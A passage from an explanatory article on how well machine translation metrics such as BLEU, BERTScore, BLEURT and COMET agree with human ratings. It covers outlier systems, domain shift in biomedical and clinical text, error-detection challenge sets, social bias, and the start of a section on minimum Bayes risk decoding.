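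$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mathrm{median}(h)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}(|h - \mathrm{median}(h)|)}$$

$h_i$ is the human score of system $i$. A system is an outlier if its $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The invented systems had ratings of 80, 78, 76 and 40, so the median is 77 and the distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 37. The median distance is 2, which makes the denominator 2.97. System D is an outlier because its $z$ is −12.5, while the other systems have $z$ values within about 1 of zero.

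The real data contained similar cases. Mathur and colleagues analysed YiSi-1, whose formula is close to BERTScore's, and YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference. They did not analyse BERTScore or BLEURT. The table shows Pearson's *r* with and without outliers.

| Language pair | Outliers removed | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
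| English–German | 2 of 22 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 2 of 22 | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | 2 of 22 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English–German, BLEU and YiSi-1 seemed almost equally good until the outliers were removed. YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the outliers included, but only because it gave the worst systems low scores. Its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the ratings. Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too highly, so leaving it out hides a real mistake. The correlations with and without outliers are therefore both worth reporting.

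Across 1,362 pairs of systems, BLEU differences often did not match human ratings. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but smaller than 3 points, raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. The same was true of about a quarter of the pairs with BLEU differences of 3 to 5 points. When the BLEU difference was not significant, raters still significantly preferred one system about half the time.

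A conference that wanted to accept only real improvements would have to require a very large BLEU gain, and would reject many good ideas. chrF, YiSi-1 and a fine-tuned metric called ESIM made fewer errors but had the same basic problem. Using several metrics helps less than one might hope, because over half of the errors made by any of the five metrics in this comparison were also made by the other four.

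### Strong systems and weak systems

In 2019, the WMT organisers found that in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings shrank as they dropped the weaker systems from the comparison. With only the best four left, it was close to zero or negative. This suggested that metrics fail on good translations in particular.

Mathur and colleagues found that four systems of similar quality are too few for a useful correlation between metric and human scores, whether the systems are good or bad. They calculated the correlation for every run of four neighboring systems in the ranking, from the worst four to the best. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differ by only one system. The correlations were just as unstable lower in the ranking, and larger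 groups showed no consistent trend with quality.

More recently, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) found the opposite trend in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. They used over 150,000 translations by 62 systems from WMT 2022 and earlier. They damaged each translation in four ways drawn at random from a list of nine, such as deleting a word, swapping two words or adding a "not". A metric's local accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scored the original above the damaged copy within one context, such as the outputs of one system or one level of quality.

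For English–German, the metrics' accuracy was low for translations with poor MQM scores and rose almost linearly as those scores improved. English–Russian and Chinese–English showed similar trends. The metrics included BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT.

This doesn't prove that metrics are better at comparing strong systems, because deleting a word obviously harms a good sentence but may hardly worsen a garbled one. The two researchers acknowledge this and add that a strong translation system would rarely leave out a word this way. Two strong systems are more likely to differ in phrasing, which is much harder to judge than a missing word.

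The ranking of the metrics also changed from one translation system to another. Deviyani and Diaz give a hypothetical example in which a team uses BLEU early in development, when output is poor, and switches to COMET later. By their test statistic, BLEURT's accuracy varied the most of any metric across the 62 systems, and COMET's was among the steadiest. They ran BLEURT through Hugging Face's software. If they kept the default checkpoint, which handles only English, the German and Russian translations may explain much of that variation.

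### Picking the best of 100 systems

In the BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues ran a test that resembles a developer's choice among many variants. They drew 100 of their hybrid systems, checked whether the system a metric scored highest also had the highest human score, and repeated this 100,000 times. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time. They report that BERTScore was consistently among the best metrics across their translation tests, including this one.

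The task is difficult because the hybrids are nearly equal by construction. Each one mixes the same real systems in about the same proportions, so they differ only by chance. Suppose that human scores for different systems' translations of one sentence have a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 3,000 sentences, the hybrids' average scores then have a standard deviation of only 0.27 points, and the best of 100 hybrids leads the second best by about 0.1 points on average. A metric that picks the second best fails the test, but the developer still gets a system that is almost as good. The average loss in human score, which Zhang and colleagues also calculated, is therefore a more useful measure than the number of times a metric picks the best hybrid.

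Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates the winner's lead. If 100 variants are equally good and each average BERTScore has an independent random error of 0.001, the top variant will score about 0.0025 above the true value. That is almost as large as WMT's 0.0029 threshold for a significant difference in BERTScore. Scoring the winner again on new sentences removes the exaggeration.

### What papers report

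Readers often have only the metric scores to go by. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% at the start of the period to 43% in 2025, when 46% of papers used LLM judges. In machine translation, 81.5% of papers reported BLEU and only about a quarter included human evaluation.

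Significance tests are often missing as well. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that a growing number drew conclusions from differences in BLEU alone, with neither a significance test nor human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues note that the survey also suggests the field's rules about how many BLEU points are enough may have arisen by habit, without scientific evidence.

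Papers also rarely explain what a gain is supposed to mean. Two annotators working with Yang and colleagues read 50 papers and found that 21% to 36% of metric mentions stated which quality the metric was meant to measure. Only 6% of the papers did so for every metric they used. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a gain of 0.006 in BERTScore is meant to reflect better grammar, fewer meaning errors or closer agreement with the reference's wording. Using LLM judges has not solved this, since only 254 of the 679 papers that used one compared its ratings with human ratings.

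Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting the score difference with a significance test and the estimated agreement with raters for a gap of that size. They released a tool that calculates this agreement for common translation metrics. They also ask reviewers not to reject a paper merely because its estimated agreement is low.

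## What happens in a domain the metric has not seen

Most of the evidence about BERTScore, BLEURT and similar metrics comes from WMT, which also supplied most of the human ratings used to train the fine-tuned metrics. A hospital checking translated leaflets or a factory translating maintenance logs needs to know whether those results hold for its own texts.

Three kinds of change can make learned metrics fail. The first is domain shift, such as a move from news to chemistry, and the second is quality drift, which happens as systems improve. BLEURT's warm-up was meant to address both. The third is a change of task, which alters what people want from the text, as when a metric trained on translations scores summaries. These changes often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a metric to fail.

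Researchers have defined "domain" by topic, by genre and by where a text comes from, according to *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026). The dissertation defines it by origin, because a topic such as "medical" can cover both clinical reports and public health texts.

### Why training on ratings is a risk

A fine-tuned metric learns which features of a text were associated with high or low ratings in its training data, but some of those features may not indicate quality in other domains. Suppose a missing verb in a news translation usually means the system failed. A metric that learns to penalise missing verbs will also mark down a correct translation of "Pump 4 down, seal leak", even though people write maintenance logs that way.

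A change of task can make the training ratings misleading. People rating translations penalise missing details, but a good summary leaves most details out. A metric may also have learned to detect garbled grammar, which stops being useful under quality drift, once every system writes grammatically.

More ratings would help, but they are scarce. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami says that this scarcity makes metrics that work without a reference more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation systems, which can often generalise if they have enough training data.

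BERTScore avoids part of the risk because it is not trained on ratings, but it is still limited by its language model. If a drug's name was rare in the model's training text, the vectors for the pieces of that name may hold little information about the drug. The model also limits the length of its input, which is why *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark for programs that write up medical visits, applied BERTScore and BLEURT only to separate sections of the notes.

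### Training on weak translations and testing on strong ones

Sellam and colleagues simulated quality drift with WMT's 2017 data, whose ratings are especially reliable. They sorted the translations by rating into ten equal groups, from $B = 1$ for the worst to $B = 10$ for the best. They then drew training and test examples at random, keeping each one with probability

$$p_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{B^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{(11 - B)^{\alpha}}$$

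The skew factor α controls how strong the drift is. At 0, the sampling keeps every example. At 1, about a third of the training examples come from the worst group. At 3, about 84% of them do, and the same share of the test examples comes from the best group.

Without the warm-up on altered Wikipedia sentences, BLEURT fell below BERTScore when the training data had a skew of 1, and below BLEU at 1.5 and above. With the warm-up, it fell below them only at 3, the most extreme setting. BLEURT and BERTScore used the same 24-layer BERT, so their comparison is fair.

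The experiment's training set shrinks as the skew grows, from 30% of the original 5,344 examples at a skew of 1 to 12%, or about 640, at a skew of 3. The version without the warm-up may have failed partly because it had too few examples, and not only because they were skewed. The strong and weak translations also came from the same year's systems, so the experiment doesn't test the new kinds of mistakes that later systems may make.

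All the metrics, including BLEU, agreed less with the raters as the share of good translations in the test set rose. BLEU is not trained, so this decline must come from the test itself, since good translations differ less in quality and are harder to rank. In the ToShip23 data, BLEU's accuracy fell as much as BLEURT-20's between the older and newer ratings, so outdated training is unlikely to be the main cause there.

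### From translations to descriptions of data

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on a different task using data from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, in which nine systems turned sets of one to five facts into English text. The data contain 4,677 sentence pairs from 223 inputs, with separate human ratings for semantics, grammar and fluency. They trained BLEURT on between none and about half of these ratings, holding out certain systems in some tests and certain inputs in others.

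An ordinary BERT fine-tuned only on WebNLG ratings needed about a third of the data to do better on most tasks than BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and TER, which counts the edits that turn the candidate into the reference. Even with that much data, it lagged behind in judging the semantics of output from systems it had not seen. With the warm-up, 836 rated pairs were enough to compete with the older metrics. The full BLEURT, which had also learned from WMT ratings, performed about as well as BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings.

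The last result matters most to users, since few have ratings for their own task. BLEURT remained usable after the change of task but lost its advantage over BERTScore. Eigler and colleagues found the same pattern for summaries and short answers.

### Biomedical translation

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, kept the task as translation but changed the subject to biomedicine. They collected about 25,000 MQM judgments of translated paper abstracts, covering 11 language pairs and 21 translation systems. All 46 annotators had worked with biomedical texts before. The abstracts already existed in two languages, but non-native speakers or machines might have written some of them, so the researchers commissioned new reference translations. A second group of linguists marked the errors in these, and a third corrected them.

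The table compares segment-level agreement on this set with agreement on WMT's 2022 data, measured by Kendall's tau. GEMBA is an early LLM judge.

| Metric | Type | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | N-gram | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | N-gram | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER | Edit count | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| BLEURT | Fine-tuned | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| COMET, 2021 version | Fine-tuned | 0.309 | 0.284 |
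| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| GEMBA | LLM judge | 0.280 | 0.159 |

The raw figures from the WMT and biomedical sets are not directly comparable, because the translations and ratings differ in many ways besides subject. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. COMET-22's lead fell from 0.162 on WMT data to 0.101 on biomedical text. BLEURT went from 0.072 above the average to 0.068 below it, while BERTScore's lead fell only from 0.074 to 0.059. They concluded that fine-tuned metrics struggle in a domain they were not trained on.

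COMET still had the highest agreement of any metric on the biomedical set, so there was no reason to choose BLEU or BERTScore over it for medical translations.

BLEURT did far worse, but this result is hard to interpret because the results table doesn't list a checkpoint. BLEURT-20 was well ahead of BERTScore in WMT's own 2022 comparison, yet here BLEURT and BERTScore are tied on WMT data. The researchers may have used an older or smaller checkpoint, so the poor result doesn't show how BLEURT-20 would have done.

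### Testing the two assumptions

The comparison depends on BLEU, chrF and TER working equally well in every domain. They may not, since the table of results shows that BLEU's agreement rose by 0.079 on biomedical text and TER's fell by 0.040. The size of COMET-22's loss depends heavily on which metric is the baseline.

| Baseline | COMET-22's lead, WMT | COMET-22's lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
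| BLEU | 0.170 | 0.056 |
| chrF | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| TER | 0.164 | 0.169 |
| BERTScore | 0.088 | 0.042 |

COMET-22 lost two thirds of its lead over BLEU but none of its lead over TER. Its lead over BERTScore fell by about half. This comparison is more informative about the effect of training, because both metrics used XLM-RoBERTa and only COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues also assumed that equal differences in tau mean equal differences in quality. This is doubtful because annotators found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% of the WMT segments. If error-free translations were spread at random, about 52% of biomedical pairs and 20% of WMT pairs would be ties between two error-free translations. With tau as defined in the first section, a metric that never gives ties could then reach at most 0.48 on the biomedical data and 0.80 on the WMT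 data.

Dividing one metric's tau by another's cancels a ceiling that affects both equally. COMET-22's tau was 1.41 times BERTScore's on WMT data and 1.19 times on biomedical text, so its advantage still shrank. Neither objection changes the direction of the result, but its size is uncertain.

The change of subject may not explain all of the shrinkage. The WMT data cover three language pairs and the biomedical data cover eleven, and COMET may have been better trained for the three in WMT. By the study's measure of shared vocabulary, biomedical text was also about as close to news (0.359) as WMT's e-commerce text was (0.349).

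### When annotators disagree

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter design, in which the same six systems translated texts from three domains and the same annotators rated all three domains for each language pair. The domains were WMT news, European Medicines Agency documents, and logs written by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The data contain 18,800 ESA annotations of translations from English into German, Korean and Chinese.

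At the segment level, the metrics seemed to work well in the new domains. For English–Chinese, the average pairwise accuracy of three fine-tuned metrics was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on the chemical logs. In every setting, at least one metric agreed with the annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

At the system level, by contrast, annotators of the chemical logs reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.96 with one another, but the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.83 with the annotators. On news, the metrics typically scored between 0.85 and 0.91, close to the human level.

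Noise in the ratings can explain why the weakness was invisible in single segments. Suppose that each annotator orders a pair of translations correctly with probability $p$, that a metric does so with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. Ignoring ties, the expected agreement is

$$A_{\text{human–human}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad A_{\text{metric–human}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If an annotator judges a pair correctly with probability $p = 0.7$ and the metric does so with probability $q = 0.8$, with independent errors, two annotators agree on 58% of pairs and the metric agrees with an annotator on 62%, so the metric looks as good as a person. If averaging raises $p$ to 0.95 and $q$ stays at 0.8, the annotators agree with each other on about 91% of pairs, but the metric agrees with an annotator on only 77%.

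Schmidt and colleagues observed something similar when they averaged the scores of several segments from the same system. On the chemical logs, agreement between annotators approached 1 as more segments were averaged, while the metrics levelled off at about 0.8. The gap between annotators and metrics widened from about 0.04 on single segments to about 0.20.

On the English–German data, replacing one annotator's rating of each segment with the average of four raised the metrics' accuracy by 0.06 on news but only by 0.03 on the medicines documents. Averaging the scores of four metrics gave no meaningful gain, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

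### What the metrics got wrong

The fine-tuned metrics scored the chemical logs too low, on average 0.37 standard deviations below the annotators' scores after standardisation. xCOMET marked 80% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong, but annotators had marked only 23% of the text that xCOMET did. On news, those figures were 46% and 27%. xCOMET apparently marked much of the chemical text as wrong because it was unfamiliar.

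If a metric penalized every system equally, their ranking wouldn't change, but comparisons of average scores between domains would be misleading. A lower COMET score for chemistry than for news may come from this penalty rather than from worse translations. GPT-4o showed little of this bias when prompted as a judge.

The fine-tuned metrics also got some rankings wrong. On German translations of medicines documents, annotators rated the commercial system DeepL well above the open model X-ALMA, but the metrics ranked X-ALMA higher. Schmidt and colleagues did not find that the metrics favored X-ALMA in Korean or Chinese, so this error may be specific to one language pair.

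### Does the newer study correct the older one?

Schmidt and colleagues also re-examined the biomedical data with WMT's tie-adjusted pairwise accuracy. For Chinese–English, no metric consistently beat a rule that declares every pair a tie. When the researchers grouped several segments, most metrics did better than chance, so the scores contained useful information that the noise and the many flawless translations had hidden.

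BLEU's performance varies by domain, so it is not a neutral baseline. For English–Russian, it beat the all-ties rule by nearly 20 percentage points on biomedical text but only barely on news. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that biomedical writing is more literal and formulaic, so a good translation is more likely to use the reference's words.

The newer study supports the earlier conclusion that fine-tuned metrics become less reliable outside their training domain, but it undermines the earlier method of measuring that loss. Apart from BLEU, it covers only metrics that work without a reference, so it includes neither BERTScore nor BLEURT and does not test whether BERTScore loses less reliability.

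Its human benchmark is also limited because the German annotators were not chemists. They were native speakers in their early twenties with experience of linguistic annotation. Two people without specialist knowledge can agree that a wrong technical term looks fine, so an agreement of 0.96 shows that the annotators were consistent but does not establish that they were right. The six systems also give only 15 pairs per language for the system-level figures.

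### Clinical notes

In medical note generation, both the domain and the task are different. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, asked five doctors to listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each, four written by programs and one by the consulting doctor. The researchers recorded how long each correction took and counted the false statements and omissions.

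The study compared 18 metrics with these results, using three references: the consulting doctor's note, the corrected version of the candidate, and the evaluating doctors' own notes. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with correction time, with signs adjusted so that higher is better. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

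| Metric | Consulting doctor's note | Corrected note | Evaluators' jottings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.780 | 0.453 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.688 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.384 | 0.646 | 0.285 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.642 | 0.098 |

On correction time, BERTScore did better than BLEU and ROUGE-L with every reference but worse than Levenshtein distance, which counts changed characters. This is partly because correction time measures editing work, and Levenshtein distance measures nearly the same thing. On the combined number of errors and omissions, averaged over the three references, BERTScore did better than Levenshtein distance, at 0.710 against 0.650.

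The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between these two metrics. The number of sentences in a note had a correlation of 0.413 with correction time, so counting sentences was more useful than BLEU when the consulting doctor's note was the reference. The doctors did not agree closely about omissions, since some write down everything and others only the most important facts.

In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023), BLEURT still correlated with an overall score for factual quality on English medical text. On one data set, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for BERTScore F1. Both metrics detected omissions better than invented statements. BLEURT's correlation was −0.69 with omissions and −0.29 with invented statements, where a more negative value is better.

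### Dialects and informal language

Dialects without a standard spelling are difficult for every kind of metric. Two writers may spell the same word differently, so an n-gram metric finds no match and a language model may break the word into unfamiliar pieces. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023) collected human judgments of translations from English into two Swiss German dialects. They found that existing metrics could not evaluate these translations reliably, especially at the segment level. Changes to the metrics' design helped, but left much room for improvement.

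Learned metrics may also be less reliable on informal writing. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave translation systems extra instructions about audience and purpose. An LLM judge then rated the translations higher, but their xCOMET scores fell in all five languages. The judge and xCOMET disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media, but in only about 10% on formal text. Training on formal text could explain this. A mismatch in style between the translations and the references is at least as likely, because the references were rather formal and scores also fell on chrF++, which is not a trained metric. This comparison also assumes that the judge is right.

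### Adapting a metric to a new domain

Zouhar and colleagues tried two ways of adapting metrics to biomedical text, using three language pairs. One, adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data, raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. The first 1,000 judgments produced more than half of the gain. At the speeds professional translators reached under ESA, 1,000 ratings would take 15 to 46 hours. Marking errors under MQM probably takes longer.

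COMET was weaker on biomedical text than on WMT data at every stage of its training, so the weakness did not come from losing an earlier ability. After one pass through WMT's direct assessment ratings, its tau on biomedical text was 0.282, and eight further passes through the MQM ratings lowered this only to 0.270.

The other approach was to further train XLM-RoBERTa, the language model behind both COMET and BERTScore, on biomedical text without ratings. As the model became better at predicting such text, BERTScore agreed more closely with the annotators, but COMET did not improve. COMET therefore seems to be limited by the ratings it was trained on rather than by its language model. BERTScore is easier to adapt because unrated medical text is plentiful. One collection in the study contains three million lines.

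## Errors the metrics miss, and systems tuned to score well

A metric's agreement with human ratings depends on which errors occur in the test data. If only one translation in a thousand turns a statement into its opposite, a metric that ignores negation can still correlate well with human ratings. In a controlled test, researchers take a good text, introduce one known error and measure how the score changes. This isolates the error's effect on the score, but it doesn't show how often real systems make that error.

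### The same words with a different meaning

PAWS is a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Its developers made the pairs by swapping words, for example changing "flights from New York to Florida" to "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues tested whether metrics score the true paraphrases among such pairs higher than the rest, and ran the same test on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora.

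The table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| chrF++ | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
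| BERT classifier trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT classifier trained on both kinds | – | 0.831 |

BERTScore does best among the metrics on PAWS, but it still gets nearly a third of the comparisons wrong. BLEU performs close to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that BERTScore's performance drops only slightly. However, CharacTER, which counts character edits, drops by less, and chrF++ improves.

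The classifier trained on ordinary sentence pairs does worse than guessing on PAWS, probably because it learned that shared words indicate a paraphrase. Adding PAWS examples to the training data largely corrects this. A fine-tuned metric may likewise need training examples of a type of error to penalise it, and BLEURT's synthetic training pairs did not include deliberate swaps of names.

### Thirty-five kinds of error

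Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a much broader test, *DEMETR*, from machine translations into English from ten languages. They corrected the serious mistakes and then altered each translation in one specific way, producing about 31,000 examples that cover 35 types of alteration. A metric succeeded when it scored the unaltered translation above the altered one, and ties counted as failures.

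They also sorted the alterations by severity. Critical errors include antonyms, added negations, wrong names and numbers, and missing subjects. Major errors include untranslated words and wrong tenses. Minor errors include swapped neighboring words and missing full stops. The table gives the percentage of errors each metric detected.

| Metric | Minor | Major | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
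| ROUGE-2 | 47.1 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
| BLEU | 72.5 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| chrF | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| COMET | 93.5 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| BERTScore | 98.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

BERTScore and BLEURT-20 miss about one error in fifty, and BLEU misses about one in five. BLEU misses some of these errors because its score can't fall when the altered word already failed to match the reference. If the reference has "written" and the translation has "spelled", replacing "spelled" with a wrong word leaves the number of matches unchanged.

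The neural metrics missed vague wording and omissions more often. When the translation used a word that was too general, such as "activities" for "ceremonies", BERTScore detected 93.6% of cases, BLEURT-20 92.7% and BLEU 69.5%. When it left out a prepositional phrase, BERTScore detected 94.2%, BLEURT-20 97.1% and BLEU 79.2%. All three metrics detected every case where the words of the whole sentence were shuffled.

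### Detecting an error and weighing it

A detection rate doesn't show how much an error costs. Karpinska and colleagues therefore compared each drop in score with the drop for an empty translation, represented by a lone full stop:

$$z = \frac{M(r, t) - M(r, t')}{M(r, t) - M(r, \text{empty})}$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $r$ the reference, $t$ the original translation and $t'$ the altered one. For BERTScore, the average $z$ was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, but 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. Suppose a translation scores 0.95 and a lone full stop scores 0.80. A wrong number then lowers the score by about 0.007 and lower case by 0.05, although a reader would much prefer the sentence without capitals to the one with the wrong number.

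The other learned metrics also weighted errors badly. Their $z$ was at most 0.07 for a wrong number, but between 0.086 and 0.72 for repeating the last word four times. Karpinska and colleagues cite Hanna and Bojar (2021), who found that BERTScore is better at detecting errors in important content words than small errors. On DEMETR, however, BERTScore detected minor errors slightly more often than critical ones.

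This example shows why a high detection rate can be misleading. The reference is "He has been unable to relieve the pain with medication." One candidate changes "unable" to "able", which reverses the meaning. Another, "He could not ease the pain with medicine", keeps the meaning but changes the wording. The BLEU scores use the exponential smoothing described earlier, and the BERTScores are based on invented similarities.

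| | "able" | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tokens that also occur in the candidate | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For the first candidate, the BERTScore calculation gives ten tokens a similarity of 0.98 and gives the pair "able" and "unable" 0.90. For the paraphrase, it gives shared tokens 0.95 and the others 0.85. Both metrics would pass a test like DEMETR if the original translation were identical to the reference, because the altered sentence would score lower. But both also rank the false statement above the true paraphrase, and that is the comparison that matters when two systems word their translations differently.

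Karpinska and colleagues did not test NUBIA, whose contradiction feature might catch such reversals.

*MISMATCH* (Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) presents a metric that also identifies which of 13 types of error a text contains, such as a negation or a wrong number ("Martha ate four apples" against "six apples"). It identified the type correctly in 98% of held-out synthetic examples, but the same rules generated these and the training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well the metric identifies errors in real output.

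### Truncated and repeated text

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged a set of human-written texts, all in the same way, and checked whether each metric's average score fell, and fell further with more damage. Most metrics passed most of the tests, and they list no failures for negation.

When He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, BERTScore's F1 did not drop as it should have. Precision rose as they removed more text, which cancelled the fall in recall. They suggest this happens because different summaries of an article tend to begin alike and diverge later. Suppose the first half of a summary matches the reference at 0.90 and the second half at 0.80, so that precision is 0.85. Removing the second half raises precision to 0.90. If recall falls from 0.85 to 0.80, F1 stays at about 0.85.

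ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test too. Every metric passed on single translated sentences from WMT, probably because the candidate and the reference were so similar that any missing text stood out.

He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. However, when they submitted the entire news article as its own summary, BERTScore recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, which lowered F1 as well. Anyone who relies on recall alone should therefore also check the length of the summaries.

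BLEURT did not always penalize heavier repetition more. Its average score for good translations was 0.716. Adding ten extra copies of the last four tokens lowered the average to 0.666, but adding thirty lowered it only to 0.689.

BLEU passed every translation test in this study despite its poor result on DEMETR because the two studies count different things. BLEU's average over a thousand sentences can fall even if its score stays the same for two hundred of them. It can therefore be adequate for detecting a fault throughout a system's output while often missing the same fault in a single sentence.

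### Social bias

Embeddings reflect the text a language model learned from, including its stereotypes. Suppose the reference is "The nurse arrived late" and the two candidates are "She arrived late" and "He arrived late". Neither pronoun is in the reference, so BLEU gives both candidates the same score. BERTScore may score one higher, because the vector for "nurse" may be closer to the vector for one pronoun than to the other.

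Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore Is Unfair*, compared social bias in metrics across six attributes, including race, gender, religion and age. They found more bias in metrics based on language models, such as BERTScore, than in traditional ones. Inserting small trained modules, called adapters, into the language model reduced the bias while largely preserving the metrics' usefulness for evaluation.

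GAMBIT+, a challenge set from WMT's 2025 evaluation, suggests that the problem persists in newer metrics. A challenge set is a collection of examples designed to expose a particular weakness. Lavie and colleagues report that GAMBIT+ contains texts that mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, each with one masculine and one feminine translation. The two translations are equally good, so they should get nearly the same score.

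All the metrics in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions differently, and most favored the masculine one overall. For nurses, midwives and cleaners, the feminine version often scored higher. After normalisation, the average gap was below 4% for some metrics and above 70% for rankedCOMET, which converts COMET-22's scores into ranks and may have turned small differences into large ones.

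GAMBIT+ targets metrics that work without a reference. A reference in a language with grammatical gender usually has to use one gendered form, so BLEU and BERTScore tend to give higher scores to candidates that use the same form, even if the source supports both.

### The wrong language or script

Some systems in the 2025 evaluation produced text in the wrong language, dialect or script. They wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, used standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and mixed other languages into Bhojpuri. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation had not flagged these problems.

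Lavie and colleagues then tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that a rater scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric and language, they chose the cutoff that gave the best F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that the metric flagged. They also scored a second human rater the same way. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

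| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| BERTScore | 84 | 51 | 50 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| BLEU | 80 | 39 | 18 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 |

BERTScore did better than COMET-22 and the n-gram metrics but much worse than a person. The Arabic figures overstate how well the metrics work. Sentinel-src scores 76% without using the translation, which is probably what a metric would get by flagging every translation, because so many of the Arabic ones were catastrophic. All the metrics' figures are also somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same data they used for the test.

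BLEU's and chrF's results for Serbian are hard to explain, because text in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score very low on both metrics. A program that checks the script of the output would catch this error with very little computation. He et al. recommend a similar check on the language, because a reference-free version of COMET scored untranslated source text slightly above good translations. It is harder for a program to distinguish Egyptian from standard Arabic.

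### Three more challenge sets

Lavie and colleagues also describe challenge sets that test for other weaknesses. CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Metrics that work without a reference, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often gave these translations high scores. Some metrics also gave unexpected scores to the unusual inputs in MSLC25, such as empty strings and mixtures of languages.

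SSA-MTE has nearly 13,000 human ratings of translations for 11 language pairs that involve Sub-Saharan African languages. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation with the ratings below 0.4, and around 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the best of the fine-tuned metrics submitted. The results don't cover BLEURT or NUBIA.

### Choosing among candidates

Researchers introduced the errors described so far on purpose. If developers use a metric to train a translation system or select its output, the system can also produce errors that the metric misses, without anyone intending it.

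Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a metric for selection. The system generates a set $C$ of candidate translations for one sentence. No reference exists at this point, so each candidate also serves as a reference for the others, and the system returns the one with the highest average score:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{h' \in C} M(h', h)$$

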